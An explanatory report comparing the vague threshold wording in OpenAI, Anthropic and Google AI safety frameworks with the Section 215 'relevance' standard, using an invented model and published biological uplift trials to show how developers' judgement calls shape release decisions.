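# Elastic threshold language in AI safety frameworks, compared with the Section 215 relevance standard

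## What is an elastic threshold, and why compare AI safety frameworks with a surveillance law?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. According to the UK Government, they pledged to state when severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable", and in the most extreme circumstances to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

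The pledge does not specify how much mitigation is adequate. "Adequately" is an elastic term, meaning a word of degree or sufficiency whose boundary is left to the judgement of whoever applies it. An elastic threshold is one that depends on such a word, and the frameworks contain many, such as "significantly increase", "meaningful assistance" and "sufficiently minimize". The company that wrote the framework usually also applies it, and that company earns money from releasing the model.

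American lawyers have already fought over an elastic term, the word "relevant" in Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. That dispute began with a secret interpretation, which later became public, and led to court rulings and a new statute. Disputes over AI thresholds are more recent, and most of the evidence on them is still inside the companies.

### From test to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risk, describes frameworks as built largely from if-then commitments. Its example is roughly that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. An invented model, Heron, illustrates where applying such a commitment requires judgement.

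Heron's developer starts with a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about. In this one, a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology tries to produce a known pathogen and gets stuck at certain steps. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches the threshold when it "significantly increases" such a person's chance of success.

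Staff then evaluate Heron. They give it exam questions, hire specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, and run a trial in which 200 volunteers plan a harmless stand-in for the real procedure. One hundred volunteers have only ordinary internet search, and 12 produce a workable plan. The other hundred also have Heron, and 21 succeed. The difference between the groups measures Heron's uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause a given harm with the model than without it. Internet search is the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge the developer assumes a person has without the model.

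Whether nine more successes in a hundred is a significant increase depends on how the increase is expressed and which baseline is used. Someone keen to release Heron can say that the success rate rose by nine percentage points, and a critic can say that it rose by three quarters. Both are correct. If the comparison group may use last year's chatbot and 18 of them succeed, Heron's uplift falls to three points, although a person with Heron is exactly as capable as before. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks because a developer who compares each new model only with earlier AI systems, and never with a world without them, can come to treat a steady growth in danger as normal progress.

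Uplift in ability is also some way short of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm that AI adds along one route as

N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm that a success does. The first product describes the world with the AI model and the second the world without it. Heron's trial yields a rough figure for P and nothing on how many people would try or how many would die.

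If the developer decides that Heron has crossed the threshold, the framework requires safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as refusals, monitoring, limits on access and protection of the model's files against theft. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that phrase is elastic too. If testers get past the refusals in 4 of 200 attempts, somebody must decide whether 4 is few enough. The company's leadership then decides whether to release, delay or withhold Heron. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

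What happens after the evaluation depends on how the developer reads "significantly". If it had judged nine points too small, no further safeguards would have been required, and nobody would have had to decide whether they were sufficient. Outsiders would also have little evidence for assessing that judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the risk a developer will tolerate is often implicit and can be seen only in how the developer responds, such as by restricting access or delaying a launch.

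### Vagueness, ambiguity and delegated judgement

People who complain of "vague" frameworks may have any of three things in mind, and the remedies differ.

Strictly speaking, a word is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Some cases are borderline only relative to a method. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Other cases are absolutely borderline, and no inquiry would settle them. Heron involves both kinds. A trial with 2,000 volunteers would show whether the nine points were a fluke, but no trial of any size would show whether nine points are "significant". Fixing the baseline helps only partly, because "significant" would still have borderline cases, just as "tall for a jockey"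 does.

Anyone who draws a line through a term's borderline cases is stipulating a meaning, which is legitimate. Philosophers judge such stipulations by how simple and useful they are and how much of ordinary usage they keep. Outsiders could judge a developer's line the same way, but only if the developer discloses where it is.

A statement is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. An invented example is "We will restrict access and pause training if our competitors do the same." The condition may apply only to the pause, or it may apply to both promises, in which case the developer has promised nothing unconditionally. The difference between these readings is not one of degree. An author can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no speaker can settle a borderline case this way. The risk is that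 an author who stays silent can choose a meaning later, once it is clear which one is less burdensome.

With delegated judgement, the text names who decides whether a condition is met. If a framework requires "safeguards that the chief executive considers sufficient", an outsider who proves the safeguards are poor has not proved a breach, because the condition depends only on the chief executive's opinion. Delegation is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that final authority typically rests with executives.

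Lawyers also distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, specifies in advance what is required, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to be decided when it is applied. AI safety frameworks consist mostly of standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, in contrast to practice in aviation or nuclear power. The developers xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are closer to rules. A score is easier to check than an adjective, but a developer that chooses its own benchmark and pass mark still has plenty of discretion.

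### The surveillance law

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the government's power to demand business records. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "tangible things", including books, papers and records, by court order if they were relevant to an authorized investigation. The orders came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in 1978. The court hears the government's surveillance applications in secret, usually with no opposing party. In June 2013 *The Guardian* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency. They revealed that the agency was collecting telephone metadata, which shows which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not the content of the calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, confirmed in its *Report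 on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) that the collection covered the calls of most Americans and that the FISC had approved it under Section 215. This was bulk collection, which a later report by the board describes as gathering large amounts of data without a specific selection term or suspicion of an individual.

The frameworks resemble Section 215 in who interprets the key word and on what evidence. An intelligence agency wanted the records, and its government proposed the meaning of "relevant" to a court that heard no one else. An AI developer wants to release its model, and it decides what "significantly" means based on tests it runs itself. The two cases differ in which reading helps the interested party. A broad reading of "relevant" gave the agency more records, whereas a developer can avoid safeguards by reading "significantly increase" narrowly, or adopt less demanding ones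 by reading "sufficiently minimize" loosely.

Most AI developers need to convince only their own leadership, which is a weaker check than the government faced under Section 215, when it had to go back to a judge about every ninety days.

The legal dispute also provides a useful test, which is whether a reading of a term has a limiting principle, meaning a reason why some cases fall outside the term. If nearly every phone record in the country is relevant, it is fair to ask what record would not be. One can likewise ask a developer what trial result would have counted as significant.

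### The question, and what would help to answer it

Nobody can list in advance every danger of a technology whose abilities change from year to year. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on that ground, citing the "important flexibility" they offer while the understanding of AI risk is still "nascent and evolving". Flexible thresholds can serve safety as well as commercial interests. A developer bound only by a number may release a model that scores below it but is dangerous in a way no one thought to measure, whereas a standard such as "significantly increases the risk" would still cover that model. A number set too low also restricts harmless models.

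However, a company that both applies a term and profits from one reading of it has a reason to favor that reading, and it can do so without being dishonest. Borderline cases have no correct answer against which to check its reading. Anterola and colleagues add that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies often rely on internal tests, and that a company with weak triggers puts competitive pressure on its rivals to match them. Developers can also rewrite the text. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. The number of revisions doesn't prove bad faith, since a company that was learning quickly would also revise often.

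Stelling and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to people expecting frameworks to serve two different purposes. A document full of "may consider" and "as appropriate" is reasonable as a guide to a company's own learning, but weak as a means for outsiders to hold the company to its word. They judge current frameworks better suited to the first purpose, but lawmakers have begun to rely on them for the second. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

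Open wording can be the best available and still be open to abuse, so the record of its use matters more than the wording alone. The flexible view gains support when developers interpret a threshold against their own interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, or saw early warnings of it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much each developer gave up. A company that adds filters and launches on schedule has given up less than one that holds a model back for months. It would also support the flexible view if developers reached the same conclusion from the same test result whether or not a rival was about to launch, or if evaluators with no stake in the product also tried and failed to put a number on "significant".

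The suspicious view would be more plausible if borderline calls always favored release, if readings had no limiting principle, if revisions loosened a term shortly before a developer needed the looser version for a particular model, or if developers wrote loosely where firmer wording was available. On the last point, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion and combined these into a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice throughout. The ceiling was 54%, and the median framework scored 18%. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the ceiling was only 39%, and the researchers suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. In governance, which covers who decides and who checks, the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, even though banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees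 and internal auditors for decades.

Scientific uncertainty is therefore a good reason to use the word "significant", but a poor reason not to say who may veto a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses developers' safety practices, found that even the newer, fuller frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Both studies are limited as evidence of motive, because a company may be stricter in practice than its document requires, or may ignore a strict document.

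## Which words in the leading frameworks leave the decision to the developer?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each set a biological threshold based on how much a model helps someone with modest skills or resources make a weapon. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way in August 2026. In September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the existing framework to a new model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April.

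Under each framework, the developer must decide five things before it knows what its own policy requires: how large a harm counts, what to compare the model with, how much of an increase matters, how good the safeguards must be, and whether careless rivals change those requirements. The wording on biological weapons compares as follows.

| Judgement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
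| Size of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "severe scale", with no figure |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None for known weapons; AI models of 2023 for novel ones | A world without generative AI |
| Degree of increase | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly help" | "uplift" that adds expected harm |
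| Safeguards | "sufficiently minimize" the risk | At least as strong as current protections; "a strong argument" recommended to the whole industry | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" |
| Careless rivals | May lower safeguards, on conditions | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Rivals' weak safeguards count in favour of release |

### The size of the harm

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. "Thousands" is somewhat imprecise, but 40 deaths clearly fall short of it and 50,000 clearly meet it. Few other terms in the three documents leave the developer so little room for interpretation.

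A firm definition can also reduce a developer's duties. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in the April 2025 revision because the risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which include the definition of severe harm. It now handles political manipulation through other policies.

OpenAI uses a much lower figure for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That document would cover an attack that killed 300 people and did little other damage, but the attack would not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

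Anthropic gives no general figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in "its plain meaning", gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. For novel weapons, it specifies consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Google distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe" without quantifying either. The distinction matters because Google requires a safety case only for models at the severe level. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment, that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

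### The baseline

In biology, OpenAI's baseline for judging its models is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The fixed date limits OpenAI's choice of comparison. In the invented Heron trial, internet search is closer to the 2021 tools than last year's chatbot is, so OpenAI would have to count an uplift of about nine points rather than the three it would get by comparing Heron with the chatbot.

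Google also excludes chatbots from its baseline, because it measures extra harm against a world without generative AI. But the two baselines treat other new tools differently. If a firm began selling an easier-to-use laboratory kit in 2024, Google's baseline would include the kit and OpenAI's would not, so under OpenAI's wording some of the kit's effect could count as the model's.

Anthropic states a baseline for novel weapons but not for known ones. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team that would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds in all. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. People in that world already have capable chatbots, so the comparison is more demanding than OpenAI's. For known weapons, "significantly help" could mean help beyond a library,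 a search engine or last year's version of Claude, Anthropic's own model.

### The degree of increase

OpenAI sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means that the baseline tools would not have provided the same help. OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningful" or "enables". With Heron, nine more volunteers in a hundred succeed and 79 still fail, and OpenAI could decide that this result meets the threshold or that it doesn't without contradicting its text.

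The version written for regulators is only slightly more exact. The only number in its tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is the year 2021, although OpenAI describes them as a system that "quantifies model capabilities". The tier for known threats repeats the "meaningful" wording, and the tier below it covers models that offer "minimal advantage" or "minor uplift". In OpenAI's examples, a model in the higher tier gives accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to find in manuals or on the open internet, and that makes troubleshooting succeed. These examples narrow the room for disagreement a little, because two biologists are more likely to agree on whether a fact is hard to find than on whether help is "meaningful".

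Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. On a literal reading, a model that helps a novice only with production meets OpenAI's threshold but may not meet Anthropic's.

The wording of Google raises a different problem. Its threshold is uplift to people with low to medium resources "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Take an invented attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a model that raises its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The additional expected harm is

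0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year.

Ten deaths probably fall short if the *addition* must be severe, but the model has crossed the threshold if it only has to make a severe *event* more likely. This is ambiguity rather than vagueness, and Google could remove it by rewriting one sentence. Google also chooses the "reference scenarios" in which it looks for uplift.

OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it sets in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The framework does not list these scores, and OpenAI does not treat them as conclusive. It leaves the decision to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

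Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its capability thresholds. If a model reaches an alert threshold, but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold, Google's response "may include updating the alert threshold". Google may also adjust alert thresholds when progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too thin. Both changes can be sensible, but a threshold does not tightly bind a developer that may move it after a model has reached it. Outsiders could judge a change only if they saw the old and new thresholds and the reasons for the change.

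Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

To "sufficiently minimize" a risk means only to make it small enough, whereas "minimize" alone would mean making it as small as possible. OpenAI gives no figure for how small is enough, but it does give a procedure. Staff identify how the harm could occur, match safeguards to each pathway, and choose how to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it. They then report the results and the remaining risk to the advisory group, which can recommend release, request more testing, or propose stronger safeguards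 or a more limited release.

OpenAI lists claims that could support a finding that safeguards are sufficient, including that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, or that monitors will catch them before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm" and "within an acceptable time frame". The second claim explains "sufficient" with two more elastic terms. If staff reported that testers had got past Heron's refusals 4 times in 200, the advisory group could call the safeguards sufficient or insufficient, and either finding would be consistent with the text.

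OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, objected that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The two descriptions are compatible, because the revision introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, which an investigator could examine afterwards, but did not specify how confident anyone must be before release.

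The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can act without the group. Leadership's powers include "accepting any residual risks". A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. An outsider who thinks the safeguards are poor therefore has to challenge both a vague term and a delegated judgement. The outsider could more easily prove that staff had skipped a report than that the chief executive had accepted too much risk.

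OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology looks stricter because it triggers a halt in development, but OpenAI controls the condition for lifting the halt. The threshold covers, for example, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", and OpenAI writes that standard.

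Google permits release once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework's glossary ties acceptable levels to the capability thresholds, which depend on the undefined word "severe". Google says that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It recommends a specific level of security against theft of the model's files, but it may depart from that level if it judges its existing security adequate or thinks the benefits of releasing the files openly outweigh the risks.

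Anthropic commits to keeping its protections against known biological weapons at least as robust as the ones it already has. These include classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. An existing system is a better benchmark than an adjective because a tester with access could compare the old filters with the new. Anthropic also recommends a more ambitious standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make "a strong argument" that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it.

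At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside review is required if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the published report has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Outside review lets someone without a financial interest in the company disagree in public, although the word "strong" remains imprecise.

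### If rivals are less careful

A developer that holds back alone may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards. All three companies make some allowance for this, which brings back the moving comparison that a fixed baseline was meant to exclude.

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement. The requirement to stay more protective is easy to meet if the other developer has hardly any safeguards.

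When the advisory group decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, one factor it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The passage on that factor does not repeat the duty to make a public acknowledgement. A model may therefore cross the threshold when compared with the tools of 2021, but need less protection because of models that competitors released recently.

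Google explicitly uses the same reasoning. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk of releasing its own "likely low". The framework does not require Google to announce that it has relied on this argument or to keep stronger safeguards than its weakest competitor. If five developers release similar models, each can truthfully claim that its own adds little risk to that of the other four, while the public faces a total risk that none of the five would have accepted alone.

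Anthropic used to promise to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, meaning one past the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the models are safe, and its own protections fall short of those competitors' protections.

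Anthropic's promises do not cover a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside those promises, but warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on the argument that its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of the competition, subject to redactions. Where that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve.

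*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI of the rewrite that introduced this structure, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. The disclosure duties are an improvement over discretion exercised without disclosure, but they do not replace the promise Anthropic dropped.

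### Terms the developers did pin down

The same companies can write precisely. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Anthropic defines doubling as one year that brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In its example, a normal year triples computing power and also triples the efficiency of algorithms, so the effective scale of AI training grows by

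3 × 3 = 9 times.

Two such years multiply it by

9 × 9 = 81 times,

so a doubled rate means growth of about 81 times in a single year. Someone who simply doubled the nine would get 18 and would declare the threshold met far too early. Anthropic also rules out a tempting substitute, which is to count a doubling of researchers' productivity as a doubling of progress.

OpenAI also gives a multiple. One sign of its Critical level of self-improvement is that a new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. Google describes a similar idea only as AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Since two competitors found a multiple, scientific uncertainty does not fully explain why Google wrote "substantially". The multiples may be badly chosen, but outsiders can at least argue about whether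 five times is too high.

Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes *or expects*. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The looser word, "expect", allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met sooner than it could have from its observations alone.

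### Outside assessments of the wording

The scoring exercise by Stelling and colleagues shows how common such gaps are. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored far above the median framework, so much of the firm language missing from one framework already exists in a competitor's. Among the three frameworks here, Google could adopt OpenAI's figure for severe harm, Anthropic could adopt Google's or OpenAI's baseline for known weapons, and OpenAI could adopt Anthropic's rule on when an outside review is compulsory.

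Such scores measure what a framework contains, and they depend on how the scorers weighted their criteria. They leave out numbers found only outside the document, such as OpenAI's indicative thresholds. A high score would not prove that a number in the text is strict enough to protect anyone. The study dates from 2025, and Anthropic and Google have since replaced their texts.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's text demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to deploy highly dangerous capabilities. The title is harsh, because the framework does require tests before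 release and safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. But the title is accurate about the final step, where the chief executive may accept any remaining risk unless the board intervenes.

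## Why has "significant uplift" not been reduced to a number?

Developers measure uplift by comparing how people with the model and people without it perform on a proxy task, which is a harmless or purely written stand-in for the dangerous task. The frameworks do not say how large the gap must be to count as "significant", and developers blame the state of the science.

### How a gap comes to look large or small

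Suppose Heron's developer replaces its planning exercise with a harder test, in which volunteers must carry out a complete but harmless procedure. With internet search alone 2% succeed, and with Heron 5% do. The developer can express the uplift as a ratio,

5% ÷ 2% = 2.5 times,

or as a difference,

5% − 2% = 3 percentage points.

The number of extra successful attacks depends on the difference between the success rates with and without AI help, and on how many people try. If the difference is three percentage points, 1,000 people attempting an attack each year would mean 30 extra successes, and ten people would mean about one every three years. A rise from 0.01% to 0.05% is a fivefold increase but adds only 0.4 successes per 1,000 attempts. The ratio is still useful when the proxy task is much easier or harder than the real one, because an analyst may then trust the relative improvement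 more than the absolute rates.

Rare successes are also hard to measure. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call the trial's power, and accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect where there is none. For success rates p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

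where 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. For 2% and 5% this comes to

7.85 × 0.0671 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585,

and a slightly more exact formula gives about 590. The developer therefore needs nearly 1,200 volunteers. Few trials are that large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, Heron's developer should expect one success without the model and about three with it, which could easily be luck.

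Statisticians call a result "significant" if chance would rarely produce it, whether or not the effect is large enough to matter. In Heron's first trial, 12 of 100 volunteers succeeded without the model and 21 of 100 with it. If Heron made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would turn up about 9% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% cut-off. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the success rate rose by three quarters.

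A stronger baseline makes Heron's uplift smaller and harder to detect. If the comparison group in the harder test is allowed to use an older chatbot and 4% of them succeed, the developer needs about 6,700 people in each group to detect the uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that control groups can be designed in many ways, and that the search engines they use now have AI built in. It recommends that developers report which effects their trial had the statistical power to detect.

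The number of attempts also changes the answer. The table assumes that each attempt at the harder test has the same chance of success and that nobody learns from failure.

| Attempts allowed | Succeed without Heron | Succeed with Heron | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 2.5 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 18.3% | 40.1% | 2.2 | 21.8 points |
| 50 | 63.6% | 92.3% | 1.5 | 28.7 points |
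| 100 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 1.1 | 12.7 points |

Heron is the same model in every row, but a developer could get a small ratio by allowing a hundred attempts or a small difference by allowing only one. A figure for "significant" therefore means little without a stated task, baseline and number of attempts, and a choice between ratio and difference.

### What the trials found

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, gives figures for uplift. It reports a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of five times or more would create "significant additional risk", and that 2.8 times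 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times. Although this was below 2.8, Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and applied them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 times, and Anthropic concluded that it did not meet the threshold.

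No model could have reached the fivefold bar in this trial. The group without the model scored 25%, and no score can exceed 100%, so the largest possible improvement was fourfold. Anthropic's alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a difference of 80 points, since only 75 points remained. The groups were tiny, too. At the extremes of the two ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%), which covers everything from acceptable to significant. The scores measure the quality of a written plan, and every participant made at least one critical failure, so a score of 63% did not mean a 63% chance of success. Even so, Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed this as the only human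 uplift trial that any of them had reported.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in a real laboratory that summer. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, again without safety filters. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted a series of tasks without human guidance, with as many tries as they liked. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

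The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved far harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but the data were compatible with ratios from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

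Other measures from the same trial looked less reassuring. On the cell-growing task, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could quote the main result and a critic the cell-growing result without either misreporting the trial. Hong and colleagues had partly guarded against such selective quoting by registering their main measure in advance.

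The proxy task can matter more than any of these choices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The study had 57 participants, ten of whom did most of the written tests, but the effect was large enough to show up clearly. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

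A reanalysis of the laboratory trial complicates that reading. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how a team from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. One task began with choosing the right components from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this step, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right components and the right method, so the hands-on success rate could have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that newer trials could find greater uplift.

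### The developers' case

When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it said that it had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". According to Anthropic, its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high either. Slower studies could settle the question in principle, but more powerful models are released before the studies finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

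The laboratory trial supports this. It ended in August 2025, its results appeared the following February, and the explanation of why the models had failed came nine months after that. Two newer models were released during the trial, and the researchers added them. Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial with ambiguous results. It did not name the trial, but the one by Hong and colleagues had appeared six days earlier, with funding from an industry body to which Anthropic belongs.

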